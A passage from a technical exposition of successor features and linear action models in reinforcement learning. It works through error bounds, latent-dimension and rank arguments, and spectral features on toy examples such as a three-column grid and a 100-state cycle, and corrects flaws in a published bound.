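| Right | 1.81 | 2.61 | 5.58 |

As in the chain, every row sums to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, because the one-hot vector for the agent's column adds 1 at each step before discounting. If a row of a learned F_a has a different sum, it contains an error, though this check works only for latent vectors whose entries always sum to 1.

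The conversion also runs backwards. Solving F_a = I + γM_aF̄ for M_a gives

M_a = (F_a − I) F̄⁻¹ / γ

Subtracting the current visit from the first row of F_right and dividing by 0.9 gives (2.90, 4.19, 2.90). This is the centre row of F̄, so multiplying by F̄⁻¹ gives (0, 1, 0), and the agent can tell that moving right from the left column leads to the centre. The agent needs F̄ as well as this row to know which column produces which discounted totals.

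Lehnert and Littman conclude that learning successor features in this form is equivalent to learning a one-step model. Successor features are specific to one policy, but each F_a fixes the first action, and only the later actions are random. The random part is the same for every first action, so the agent can undo it and use the random policy's F_a to compute the values of other policies. For the policy that always moves right, the values are w + γM_right w + γ²M_right² w + …, which gives 9, 10 and 10 when w = (0, 1, 1). With one-hot vectors, the derivation works for any latent policy, because each row of F̄ can use that column's own action probabilities.

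The recovered transitions are between latent vectors, not states. The agent could not work out from F_right which row of the grid it is in.

### Three kinds of error

A learned model is rarely exact. Lehnert and Littman measure how far off it is with three numbers, each the largest error over all states and actions:

ε_r = max | r(s, a) − φ(s)ᵀ w_a |

ε_p = max ‖ E[ φ(s′)ᵀ | s, a ] − φ(s)ᵀ M_a ‖

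ε_ψ = max ‖ φ(s)ᵀ + γ E[ φ(s′)ᵀ | s, a ] F̄ − φ(s)ᵀ F_a ‖

For infinitely many states, the maximum becomes a supremum. The reward error ε_r and the transition error ε_p compare predictions with true values. The successor feature error ε_ψ compares two predictions, one made now and one made a step later, so it measures how badly the model violates the Bellman equation. The distance between φ(s)ᵀF_a and the true successor features is at most ε_ψ/(1 − γ), because each later step can add another discounted error. With γ = 0.9, this bound is ten times ε_ψ.

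Suppose the agent's model of column world is exact except for the row for moving right from the left column, which it has learned as (0.01, 0.99, 0) instead of (0, 1, 0). The agent therefore predicts that this move fails 1% of the time. Then ε_r = 0 and ε_p = √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014. If the agent computes its F_a from these matrices, ε_ψ ≈ 0.024.

### Predicting the reward T steps ahead

How much can such errors grow when the agent predicts a reward many steps ahead? Let W be the largest norm of any w_a and M, without a subscript, the largest norm of any M_a. For every state and every sequence of T actions,

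| φ(s)ᵀ M_{a₁} ⋯ M_{a_{T−1}} w_{a_T} − E[ r_T | s, a₁, …, a_T ] | ≤ ε_r + ε_p W (1 + M + M² + … + M^{T−2})

For T = 1 the sum is empty, and the claim is just the definition of ε_r.

Now suppose the bound holds for T steps from every state, and consider T + 1 steps. Let b = M_{a₂} ⋯ M_{a_T} w_{a_{T+1}}, the part of the prediction after the first action. The model predicts φ(s)ᵀM_{a₁}b. With the exact expected next latent vector, it would predict E[φ(s₂)ᵀ | s, a₁]b. These two predictions differ by at most ε_p times the norm of b. Since b is a product of T − 1 matrices and one weight vector, its norm is at most M^{T−1}W, so the difference is at most ε_p W M^{T−1}.

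The remaining error is the error in a T-step prediction that starts from s₂, averaged over the possible states s₂. By assumption this is at most ε_r + ε_p W (1 + … + M^{T−2}). Adding the two parts extends the sum by M^{T−1}, which gives the bound for T + 1 steps.

Lehnert and Littman print the sum as M + M² + … + M^{T−1}, which is M times the correct sum. Their induction step adds the term M^{T−1}, as above, but then extends the printed sum as if the new term were M^T. The printed bound still holds if M ≥ 1, because the printed sum is then at least as large as the correct one, but it can be false if M < 1.

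One latent dimension is enough to show this. Suppose φ(s) = 1 in every state and every action gives a reward of 1. An agent has learned the correct reward weight, w = 1, but a transition factor of 0.5 instead of 1. Then ε_r = 0, ε_p = 0.5, W = 1 and M = 0.5. The agent predicts 0.5 for the second reward, an error of 0.5. The printed bound is only 0.25, while the corrected bound equals the error. For the third reward, the error is 0.75, the printed bound is 0.375 and the corrected bound is 0.75.

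The error is harmless in the one-hot case as long as each row of M_a is a probability distribution. The squares of n probabilities that sum to 1 add up to at least 1/n, so n such rows give a norm of at least 1.

### The norm makes the bound explode

The larger problem with the bound is that M is usually well above 1. Lehnert and Littman use the Frobenius norm, which is √n for a matrix that shuffles n one-hot vectors, because the matrix has n entries equal to 1. The bound therefore lets errors grow by a factor of √n per step, even though multiplying an error by this matrix never makes it larger, however many times it is done. Lehnert and Littman attribute exponential growth to transition matrices that are "expansions", but M > 1 does not imply that a matrix lengthens any vector.

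The proof uses the norm only to limit how much M_a stretches a vector. The operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix lengthens any vector, is the smallest number that does this. It equals 1 for a shuffle, so with the operator norm the same proof gives an error that grows only linearly with T. The operator norm still exceeds 1 when a move merges two classes. For example, moving right takes both the centre and the right column to the right column, and its operator norm is √2.

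For one-hot vectors, a better measure is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, paired with the largest absolute entry of w_a. A matrix whose rows are probabilities never increases this sum, so the bound becomes ε_r plus (T − 1) times the transition error times the largest absolute reward weight. The table applies all three to the slightly wrong model from above, whose true reward error is at most 0.01 at every horizon.

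| How the bound measures matrices | Growth factor M | Bound at T = 10 | Bound at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.81 | 931 |
| Operator norm | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1.04 | 34.9 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Rewards in column world are 0 or 1, so the first two rows are useless by the tenth step. The true error stays small because the two possible positions, the real one and the one a step behind, merge again whenever the agent returns to the left column. A bound that depends only on the size of the matrices cannot account for this.

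Choosing different latent vectors does not solve the problem. Moving up leaves the column unchanged, so an exact model with three independent latent vectors must have M_up = I, and the 3 × 3 identity matrix has Frobenius norm √3. Lehnert and Littman report that keeping latent vectors near length 1 during training tends to give M ≈ 1, but no exact three-dimensional model of column world can have M ≈ 1 under the norm they use. By the theorem, reward errors still vanish for any fixed T as ε_r and ε_p go to zero, and this does not depend on the norm.

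### From successor feature errors to transition errors

The T-step bound needs ε_p, but an agent that learns successor features controls ε_ψ. Lehnert and Littman connect the two with a lemma:

ε_p ≤ ε_ψ (1 + γM)/γ + CΔ, with C = (1 + γ)(1 + γM)N / (γ(1 − γM))

Here N is the largest length of any latent vector, and Δ is the largest norm of I + γM_aF̄ − F_a. If the agent computes the M_a from the F_a with the conversion formula, Δ is zero. It is positive if the agent has fitted the two sets of matrices separately and they are inconsistent.

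The constant C has 1 − γM in its denominator. In column world, γM = 0.9 × 1.73 = 1.56, so the denominator is negative, and a larger disagreement Δ would reduce the lemma's bound on ε_p. The proof step that introduces the fraction is valid only if γM is below 1. Under the Frobenius norm, most one-hot models with more than one class don't meet this condition.

A shorter argument avoids the fraction. Let e be the transition error for one state and action, E[φ(s′)ᵀ | s, a] − φ(s)ᵀM_a, and d the corresponding successor feature error. Inserting the definition of e into that of d gives

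d = γ e F̄ + φ(s)ᵀ ( I + γM_aF̄ − F_a )

Solving for e and taking norms gives

ε_p ≤ ( ε_ψ + NΔ ) ‖F̄⁻¹‖ / γ

where ‖F̄⁻¹‖ is the operator norm. This requires only that F̄ has an inverse. In column world F̄⁻¹ = I − 0.9M̄ has operator norm 0.775, so with Δ = 0 the transition error is at most 0.86 times ε_ψ. The slightly wrong model fits this, with ε_p ≈ 0.014 and ε_ψ ≈ 0.024.

The factor is larger in the other direction. When Δ = 0, ε_ψ can be up to γ‖F̄‖ times ε_p, a factor of 9 in column world. A small transition error can come with a noticeably larger successor feature error because F̄ adds up the transition error's effects over all later steps.

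### Values of other latent policies

Lehnert and Littman also bound the error in values. For a latent policy π, they take a weight vector v with q_a = w_a + γM_a v for each action, and claim that

| V^π(s) − φ(s)ᵀv | ≤ ( ε_r + γ ε_p ‖v‖ ) / (1 − γ)

No power of M appears here, because v already contains all later rewards. For the slightly wrong model and the random policy, the bound is 0.76, while the actual error is about 0.01. The bound is loose, but it does not get worse with the horizon.

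The theorem is stated for every latent policy and any real-valued latent vectors, but it does not hold that generally. A counterexample has three states X, Y and Z, each leading only to itself, with latent vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Action a gives a reward of 1 in X, 0 in Y and ½ in Z, and action b always gives 0. A linear action model fits this task without error, with M_a = M_b = I, w_a = (1, 0) and w_b = (0, 0). With γ = 0.9, the latent policy that chooses a in X and b in Y and Z has values 10, 0 and 0 in the three states. A linear function of the latent vectors that fits the values of X and Y must give Z their average, 5, so it cannot fit all three, although the error should be zero according to the theorem.

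The proof assumes that averaging the q_a, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, gives another weighted sum of the entries of φ(s). This is true for one-hot vectors and for policies with the same action probabilities in every state, but not for the policy above. The same restriction applied to the average reward weights w̄ in the previous section.

### Features that only change in size

So far the matrix F̄ has mixed the features, so each predicted total depends on several entries of φ(s). In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) choose features that don't need to be mixed.

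They view a feature as a list of numbers, one for each state (or, in their method, one for each state-action pair). Multiplying this list by the policy's transition matrix P gives the feature's expected value one step later. Successor features are a linear function of the current features exactly when every such product is a weighted sum of the features. The set of all weighted sums is then invariant under P. They collect the weights in a matrix K and obtain (I − γK)⁻¹ as the coefficients of the linear function, which is the formula for F̄ with rows and columns exchanged.

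The simplest case is an eigenvector of P, a list φ_i that P merely multiplies by a number λ_i, its eigenvalue. After k steps the expected value of the feature is λ_iᵏ φ_i, so the discounted sum is

ψ_i = φ_i (1 + γλ_i + γ²λ_i² + …) = φ_i / (1 − γλ_i)

The agent computes the successor features ψ by multiplying each feature by a constant, so it doesn't have to learn ψ. When the reward changes, it only has to fit new reward weights.

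The matrix M̄ of column world has three eigenvectors:

| Left, centre, right | Eigenvalue λ | Multiplier 1/(1 − 0.9λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.75 | 3.08 |
| 1, −2, 1 | 0.25 | 1.29 |

A feature that changes slowly from one column to the next keeps most of its value after a random move, so it has a large multiplier. The random policy's average rewards, (0, 0.25, 0.75), are 0.333 times the first feature, minus 0.375 times the second, plus 0.042 times the third. Multiplying each weight by its feature's multiplier gives 3.33, −1.15 and 0.05. For the left column, these add up to 2.23, the same value that the Bellman equation gave.

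Suppose the agent keeps only the first two features. The left, centre and right columns then have the latent vectors (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). Up to a change of units, these are the pairs (1, k) from the first section, for which no matrix could represent a move to the right. Under the random policy, the successor features are still an exact linear function of the latent vectors, with the first entry multiplied by 10 and the second by 3.08. But if the agent first moves right and then acts at random, the second successor feature is 1 from the left column, −2.77 from the centre and −3.77 from the right. No linear map can fit all three values, because it would have to put the centre halfway between the other two, at −1.38.

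A set of features can therefore be invariant under the average of the actions without being invariant under each of them. The linear successor feature model has one matrix per action, so it needs invariance under each action. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues generalise the argument by pointing out that in a maze with walls, moving right then up can end in a different cell from moving up then right, so the actions' matrices generally have no common set of eigenvectors. They solve this by defining each feature on state-action pairs, which makes the action part of the feature vector, so one matrix for the policy is enough.

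### Grid cells as a set of features

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues model their features on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that earlier neuroscience identified with eigenvectors of the successor representation. They compute the eigenvectors once, for a reference policy that moves at random, and keep the ones that vary most slowly. The agent then picks the action with the highest value under the random policy. It doesn't have to recompute the features when its behaviour changes, but it gets only one step of policy improvement over the random policy.

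That one step is enough if the task has a single goal, deterministic moves and exact values. The best action then either reaches the goal or leads to a state whose value is at least 1/γ times as high. Values are bounded, so the agent must eventually reach the goal. The argument fails when rewards can be both positive and negative. The researchers describe a mouse separated from cheese by a narrow corridor with lava on both sides. A random walker in the corridor would almost certainly touch the lava, so the corridor has a negative value and the mouse never enters it.

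The experiment used a 12×12 maze with 84 free cells, which gives 336 cell-action pairs, and the method used 128 eigenvectors. The goal alternated between two places every 250,000 steps. Two versions of the agent, one with features computed in advance and one that built them from its own moves, stayed near the maximum return, with brief drops after each change. SimpleSF, a method that learns successor features from images, and DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent, lost most of their return each time the goal moved.

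The agents did not have equal information. The version with precomputed features started from a million-step random walk that had covered every transition, and the other version was given its current cell, while SimpleSF and DQN had to learn from images. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues say the comparison should not count as a head-to-head result, but it does show how quickly an agent can adapt to a new goal when it already has good features and only has to fit reward weights.

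The formula for ψ is also only approximate in their agents. The random walk's transition matrix over pairs is not symmetric, so its eigenvectors may be complex. The researchers therefore replace the walk with one that follows each transition forwards or backwards with equal probability, and the multipliers are exact only for this replacement. In this maze, acting greedily on the random policy's exact values would already give shortest paths to both goals. The researchers therefore attribute the small remaining gap between the agents' return and the maximum to the replacement walk, the limited number of features and errors in the learned reward weights.

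Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Proto Successor Measure* that eigenvectors taken from a random policy usually cannot represent all value functions. In column world, for example, the policy that always moves right has the values 9, 10 and 10 in the left, centre and right columns. The first two eigenvectors cannot represent these values, because any weighted sum of them changes by the same amount from left to centre as from centre to right. Adding the third eigenvector solves this, but then the agent has as many features as there are columns.

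## What the number of latent dimensions limits

Column world has nine cells but needs only three features. A designer has to choose the latent dimension n in advance, even without knowing how many features a task needs, so it matters what a small n rules out. Lehnert and Littman call n "a bound on the degree of compression" of the state space.

Only n different one-hot vectors with n entries exist, so a one-hot φ sorts the states into at most n classes. If n = 3, at least three of the nine cells must share a vector. If n = 9, every cell can have its own vector, and φ might not group any cells together. Lehnert and Littman prove that if a one-hot model predicts the next latent vectors and rewards without error, then states with the same vector are bisimilar, so such a model needs at least one dimension for each class of bisimilar states.

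The number of dimensions does not limit how many distinct real-valued latent vectors an agent can use. Two dimensions can hold any number of them, for example as points on a circle. Even one dimension is enough if the agent numbers the states and uses each state's number as its latent vector. Lehnert and Littman acknowledge this, but expect a small number of dimensions to push the learning algorithm towards nearly equal vectors for different states.

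The number of latent dimensions, n, limits the rank of a linear model's predictions, because the model can only take weighted sums of the latent vector's n entries. If the agent could apply any function to the latent vector, n would not limit its predictions, because a single entry could hold the state's number and the function could look up the prediction for that state.

### The rank of the reward predictions

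Suppose there are finitely many states. Let R be a matrix with one row for every state and one column for every finite sequence of actions. The entry for state s and the sequence a₁, …, a_t is the expected reward for the last action, E[r_t | s, a₁, …, a_t]. Three of the columns for column world are:

| Start | Up | Right | Right, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Centre | 0 | 1 | 1 |
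| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest n for which a linear action model can predict every entry of R exactly is the rank of R.

An exact model needs at least as many latent dimensions as the rank of R. For state s and action sequence a₁, …, a_t, an exact model with n dimensions predicts φ(s) · g, where g = M_{a₁} ⋯ M_{a_{t−1}} w_{a_t} depends on the sequence but not on the state. Hence R = ΦG, where the rows of Φ are the latent vectors and the columns of G are the vectors g. Every column of R is a weighted sum of the n columns of Φ, so the rank of R is at most n.

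To see that the rank is enough, call it d and choose d action sequences σ₁, …, σ_d whose columns in R are linearly independent. Use the expected rewards for these sequences as the latent vector:

φ(s) = ( R(s, σ₁), …, R(s, σ_d) )

Every column of R is a weighted sum of the chosen ones. This holds for the columns of single actions, which gives the reward weights w_a. For the transitions, consider the expected value of entry j after action a:

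E[ φ_j(s′) | s, a ] = Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) R(s′, σ_j) = R(s, aσ_j)

Here aσ_j is the sequence a followed by σ_j. Its column is also in R, so it is a weighted sum of the chosen columns, and the weights form column j of M_a. The model therefore makes no error in rewards or transitions.

The same minimum applies to linear successor feature models for the random policy. The formula F_a = I + γM_aF̄ turns the exact action model into an exact successor feature model with the same n, and the reverse formula turns an exact successor feature model back into an action model. (If the features are linearly dependent, the agent first has to drop the redundant ones.)

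R has infinitely many columns, but a short calculation finds its rank. The calculation starts with the columns for single actions, then repeatedly adds an action in front of each sequence and checks whether any new column is linearly independent of the earlier ones. It can stop at the first round that adds no independent column, because no later round will add one. In column world the single actions give (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and "right, right" adds (1, 1, 1). These three columns are independent and R has only three different rows, so its rank is 3. The construction in the proof uses the rewards for going up, going right, and going right twice as the latent vector, which is (0, 0, 1) for the left column, (0, 1, 1) for the centre and (1, 1, 1) for the right.

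A similar measure appeared much earlier in work on predictive state representations, which describe a system by predictions of its future observations. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) defines the linear dimension of a system as the rank of a matrix of predictions, with histories as rows and possible futures as columns. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) notes that a model with hidden states needs at least as many of them as this rank. The matrix R contains only expected rewards, so its rank can be much lower than that of a matrix that covers everything the agent might observe.

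The rank can also be lower than the number of bisimilar classes. Lehnert and Littman give an example with five states, no two of them bisimilar. State A leads to C, and B leads to D or E with equal probability. The agent then stays there and receives 0.5 per step in C, 1 per step in one of D and E, and 0 in the other. A one-hot model needs five dimensions, and they use a real-valued representation with three. The rank of R is 2. The two entries of each latent vector can be the expected rewards for the next step and the one after it. If D has reward 1, the vectors are then (0, 0.5) for A and B, (0.5, 0.5) for C, (1, 1) for D and (0, 0) for E.

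### A hundred states in two dimensions

How far apart can rank and number of states be? Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, study agents that must act well on a reward they see only after training. One of their examples is a cycle, in which the agent can move left or right. For 100 states, the features are

φ(s) = ( cos(2πs/100), sin(2πs/100) )

These vectors are 100 points on a circle, 3.6 degrees apart. Each move right or left rotates the vector by 3.6 degrees, and a rotation is a linear map, so the two-dimensional model predicts every transition exactly. The matrix M_right has the rows (0.998, 0.063) and (−0.063, 0.998), and M_left is the same with the signs of the two 0.063s swapped. The average of the two matrices is 0.998 times the identity matrix, so with γ = 0.9 the successor features of a state under the random policy are 9.83 times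 its latent vector.

Every state has a different latent vector, although the model has 50 times fewer dimensions than states. The vectors of neighbouring states are 0.063 apart, and those of opposite states are 2 apart. The claim that n bounds the compression of the state space is therefore false for real-valued vectors, even when the model is exact.

Suppose the reward in state s is cos(2πs/100). After any sequence of moves, the reward is the cosine of a shifted position, which is a weighted sum of the cosine and sine of the original position. So R has rank 2, and these two features are enough to predict every reward.

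An agent that knows the features can learn this reward from two observations, because it only has to find two weights. If it receives 1 in state 0 and 0.809 in state 10, the only weights that fit are (1, 0), and these give the correct reward in the other 98 states, such as −1 in state 50. Any two different states work unless they are opposite each other. States 0 and 50, for example, have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their rewards don't determine the weight on the sine. An agent with one-hot features would have to visit all 100 states to learn the same rewards.

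The two states should also not be too close together if rewards are noisy. If the agent observes the rewards at states 0 and 1 and the second observation is off by 0.01, its weight for the sine is off by 0.01/0.063, or about 0.16. With states 0 and 25, the same error changes the weight by only 0.01. The agent also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the two features, and it needs at least a third observation to detect that this is false.

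### A reward at a single state

Now let the reward be 1 in one goal state and 0 elsewhere. The column of R for the reward after j moves to the right has a single 1, j places to the left of the goal. The 100 shifts give 100 independent columns, so exact prediction needs 100 dimensions. The transitions have not changed, and the two features still predict them perfectly.

The best the two features can do is a least-squares fit. For a goal g, the fitted weights are φ(g)/50, and the fitted reward in state s is

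0.02 × cos(2π(s − g)/100)

The predicted reward at the goal is 0.02 instead of 1, so the reward error ε_r is 0.98. With γ = 0.9, the general bound on the value error is 0.98/(1 − 0.9) = 9.8. True values cannot exceed 10, so this bound guarantees almost nothing.

Yet the fitted reward is highest at the goal and falls steadily on both sides, so an agent that maximises it takes the shortest route to the goal. The agent has to move at every step, so after reaching the goal it steps away and back again. The table compares the true values of this policy with the values computed from the fitted reward.

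| Steps from the goal | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.03 | −0.15 |

The estimates are far off, and one has the wrong sign, but they are in the right order. Touati and colleagues conclude that two features are enough to reach any state on the cycle. A grid with several directions requires one sine and one cosine for each direction, so four features suffice for all 10,000 possible goals on a 100 × 100 grid whose edges wrap around.

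Touati and colleagues note that reaching a goal is only one kind of task. A task with two goals already causes problems. If states 0 and 30 both give a reward of 1, the fitted reward peaks halfway between them, at state 15, and the agent moves back and forth near there without collecting any reward. If the two goals are opposite each other, their contributions cancel and the fitted reward is 0 everywhere.

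More features can also make the behaviour worse. A second pair, cos(4πs/100) and sin(4πs/100), goes through two full waves around the cycle. Adding it improves the fit for a single goal slightly, lowering the total squared error from 0.98 to 0.96. But the fitted reward is now 0.04 at the goal and 0 at the opposite state, and it falls to about −0.02 in between. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at the opposite state estimates a return of about 0 for staying there and about −0.06 for crossing the dip to the goal, so it never reaches the goal. With γ = 0.99, later rewards count for more, and crossing has the higher estimated return.

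### Why a small n still draws states together

Lehnert and Littman's training pulled the cells of column world into three clusters, even though real-valued vectors can keep any number of states apart. They trained with n = 3, which is the rank of R, and with that many dimensions an exact model must form these clusters.

Since R = ΦG, G must have n independent rows when n equals the rank of R. We can then pick n columns of G that form an invertible matrix and solve for Φ. Each state's latent vector is therefore a fixed linear function of its row in R. States with equal rows in R, such as the three cells of a grid column, must have equal latent vectors. States with nearly equal rows have nearly equal vectors, unless the inverse of the chosen matrix magnifies the difference.

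On the cycle with the cosine reward, n = 2 is also the rank, but no two states have the same row in R. An exact model must therefore represent all 100 states differently. The reward predictions determine which states merge, and a small n only leaves less room for other information.

If n is larger than the rank, the model has room for extra features, but an exact model has to predict those too. Suppose a feature in column world depends only on the row, with values f₁, f₂ and f₃ from top to bottom. After a move up, its values are f₁, f₁ and f₂, and after a move down they are f₂, f₃ and f₃. A linear model needs both sets of values to be weighted sums of its features. Unless f₁, f₂ and f₃ are all equal, this takes two dimensions in addition to the three for the columns. Features that mix rows and columns need at least as many. An exact model with independent features can therefore have 3, 5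 or 9 dimensions, but not 4. If n is 4, one feature is redundant, and all the cells in a column still share one vector. If n is 5, an exact model can use three entries for the column and two for the row, which gives each of the nine cells its own vector.

Something similar happens in training, although the learned models are only approximate. The loss penalises errors in predicting latent vectors as well as errors in predicting rewards. Information that does not help to predict rewards adds to the loss if the linear map cannot predict how it changes from step to step. Removing this information from the latent vectors reduces that part of the loss, so states that differ only in such information move closer together. However, gradient descent may not find the best solution, and if n is large enough, the loss does not require states to merge.

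### Too few or too many dimensions

If n is below the rank, some predictions must be wrong. Suppose a model of column world has two dimensions and fits all single-step rewards exactly. Moving up, down or right from the left column gives no reward, so the left column's vector must have a dot product of 0 with two independent weight vectors. In two dimensions, only (0, 0) does this. Any linear prediction from (0, 0) is 0, so the model also predicts a reward of 0 for going right twice from the left column, where the true reward is 1. An agent with this model would value the left column at 0 under every policy, although the true value of always moving right is 9.

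The model could avoid this by fitting the first reward less well in exchange for better predictions later on. The errors it makes depend on how the loss weights them. The best least-squares approximation with n dimensions keeps the n directions in which the rows of R differ most and drops the rest. States that differ only in the dropped directions become indistinguishable, even if the difference matters for a decision.

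With too many latent dimensions, the agent needs more data to learn. Each action's matrix M_a has n² weights for n dimensions, so on the cycle it has 4 weights with two features and 10,000 with one-hot vectors. With one-hot vectors, the agent learns each row only from visits to one state.

A large n does not guarantee that the extra dimensions carry any information. Touati and colleagues gave several methods 100 dimensions for Maze, a continuous maze with four rooms. They measured how many independent directions the learned features used by averaging φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ over 100,000 states and counting the eigenvalues above 0.0001. Features from an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the state from its latent vector, used 31% of the dimensions. Features trained to predict the next state used 15%. Methods based on low-rank models of where the agent will be later used all 100, and these were the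 methods that solved the goal-reaching tasks.

Touati and colleagues attribute the low counts to the task, in which a network can reconstruct the agent's position from the features (x, y) alone. These features describe the state well, but they don't let an agent with successor features reach arbitrary goals. A weighted sum ax + by always increases in one direction, so it peaks at a wall or corner and can't peak at a goal in the middle of a room. They warn that a loss that forces the features to use all dimensions need not help, since a network could satisfy it by keeping (x, y) and inflating irrelevant features.

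### The rank of the successor representation

If any state may become a goal, the agent in effect needs the whole successor representation Ψ, the table of expected discounted visits. Its inverse is I − γP, as Lehnert and Littman note, so Ψ always has full rank, and no representation with fewer dimensions than states can reproduce it exactly. A smaller representation may still approximate Ψ well if a few directions in the table matter much more than the others.

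The singular values of a matrix determine how well a matrix of lower rank can approximate it. They are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank. Keeping only the n largest gives the closest matrix of rank n in the least-squares sense, and little is lost if the discarded values are small.

On the cycle of 100 states, the relevant directions under the random policy are waves such as cos(2πjs/100), where j is the number of full waves around the cycle. One random step multiplies wave j by its eigenvalue, cos(2πj/100), and Ψ multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ cos(2πj/100)). The singular values are the absolute values of these multipliers. The last column of the table includes only visits from the tenth step onwards, so it equals the successor value times the tenth power of the eigenvalue.

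| Full waves j | One step | Successor representation, γ = 0.9 | First ten steps skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 9.83 | 9.63 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 6.94 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 3.68 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Touati and colleagues use this cycle to argue that a low-rank model suits long-run visits but not single steps. Half of the one-step eigenvalues have an absolute value above 0.7, so no small group stands out. (They write that half lie between 0.7 and 1, which is true only of the absolute values.) Summing over many steps spreads the values out. As γ approaches 1, wave j has a value of about 507/j², so the first few waves dominate. At γ = 0.9 the spread is much weaker, and wave 5 still has 69% of the largest value.

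Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025), in *Shift Before You Learn*, dispute that the successor representation is approximately low-rank. They prove that each of its singular values lies between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, the lower bound is about 0.53, which wave 50 reaches. Any approximation that keeps fewer than all the dimensions therefore misses a direction with a singular value of about 0.53 or more.

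Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a good approximation. Touati and colleagues compare the large values with the small ones, whereas Dubail and colleagues want every state's predictions to be accurate. A small number of latent dimensions can't achieve this, because the agent's current visit adds the identity matrix to Ψ, and that matrix has full rank. More generally, predictions about the next few steps depend on exactly where the agent is.

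Dubail and colleagues therefore skip the first k steps. Their k-shifted successor measure, Pᵏ(I − γP)⁻¹, describes visits from step k onwards. They work with state–action pairs instead of states, but the idea is the same. If an agent wanders at random through four rooms connected by narrow doors, after a while it could be almost anywhere in its starting room but has probably not left it. Its later visits then depend mostly on which room it started in, so the matrix has roughly four different rows and a rank of roughly 4.

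Dubail and colleagues prove a version of this for a random walk on four connected regions. The shift needed depends on how quickly the agent's position within a region becomes nearly independent of where it started there. If each region is densely connected internally, a shift on the order of log N is enough for N states, while spreading through all four regions takes on the order of N log N steps. They say the difference between these times is mild when the rooms are two-dimensional grids.

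They also computed the matrices for a 15 × 15 grid with four rooms, under the random policy with γ = 0.97 and a 0.1 probability of staying in place. Without this chance of staying, a random walk on a grid alternates forever between two sets of cells, which is why the value in the last row of the table above stays at 0.53. With larger shifts, the singular values beyond the fourth became small, and skipping 4 to 10 steps was enough for four dimensions to approximate Pᵏ. Four dimensions capture how to get from room to room, but Dubail and colleagues expect that finding a particular cell takes more.

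The main experiment on whether skipping steps helps an agent act used a maze with 104 states and 4 actions, so the matrix had 416 rows, and γ was 0.95. The agent received a random goal and picked the action with the highest entry for that goal in a low-rank version of the matrix. Results were averaged over 100 goals and five runs. When the low-rank version came from the true matrix, the shift that skips steps made the agent reach goals more often at low ranks, especially when ending up within two steps of the goal counted as success.

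When the agent learned the matrix from data by temporal differences, it performed worse with large shifts, because visits far in the future are harder to estimate. With the rank fixed at 40, a shift of 3 steps worked best for every amount of data. In a smaller and a larger maze, shifts of 3 or 5 were often best. Large shifts did less harm when the agent first estimated the one-step transitions and computed the shifted matrix from them. This method requires storing the full transition matrix, which is possible with 104 states but not in large or continuous spaces.

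These results apply to tasks whose only reward is at the goal. A shift removes the information that an agent needs to avoid a penalty one step away, and Dubail and colleagues suggest combining the shifted matrix with estimates of nearby transitions. In a linear successor feature model, F_a always includes the first steps. If rewards depend on the exact position, as on the cycle with a single goal, a model with a small n will predict the wrong rewards for the next few steps even when it describes the distant future well.

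### The best features for unknown tasks

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) identifies the best features to choose when the designer can use only n of them and does not know the rewards in advance. It assumes an agent that has to stay close to a reference policy π₀, such as the one that collected its data. At each step, the agent incurs a penalty of T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and π₀, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. The results hold for large T, up to an error on the order of 1/T².

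The agent uses the n features and their successor features under π₀ to estimate the action values as before. It then turns this estimate, Q̂, into action probabilities proportional to

π₀(s, a) exp( Q̂(s, a) / T )

An error that adds the same amount to Q̂ for every action in a state does not change these probabilities. Ollivier proves that the agent's loss depends only on Q̂'s errors in the differences in value between actions in the same state. The best features are therefore the rewards that produce the largest such differences for their size. They are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that can be computed from π₀ and the transitions. The expected gain over π₀ is proportional to the sum of the n largest eigenvalues, so the gain from adding one more dimension is proportional to the next eigenvalue.

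Ollivier averages over three kinds of random tasks: independent random rewards everywhere, a single random goal, and several rewards of random size at random places. The best features are the same for all three. In deterministic environments with γ close to 1, they vary slowly and capture how the reward changes over long distances. With γ near 0, only the next reward matters, and the best features vary quickly, which distinguishes the actions available in one state. The slowly varying features resemble the eigenvectors of the previous section, and the two coincide if the random walk looks the same forwards and backwards. This condition fails for a moving object whose speed is part of the state, because a single action cannot reverse its speed.

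Ollivier shows that features cannot be chosen by the simpler method of checking how badly the estimated values violate the Bellman equation. The estimate Q̂ solves the Bellman equation for the fitted reward, so the violation is the fitted reward minus the true one. For random rewards, the expected squared size of this difference is the number of state–action pairs minus n. The cycle has 200 pairs, so any two independent features give an average squared violation of 198, whether they are useful or not.

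The cycle also shows how much the answer depends on the agent's freedom to leave π₀. Let π₀ be the random policy and the reward a wave cos(2πjs/100). Its value function is the same wave divided by 1 − γ cos(2πj/100), and the value of moving right instead of left varies along the cycle with an amplitude proportional to

γ sin(2πj/100) / ( 1 − γ cos(2πj/100) )

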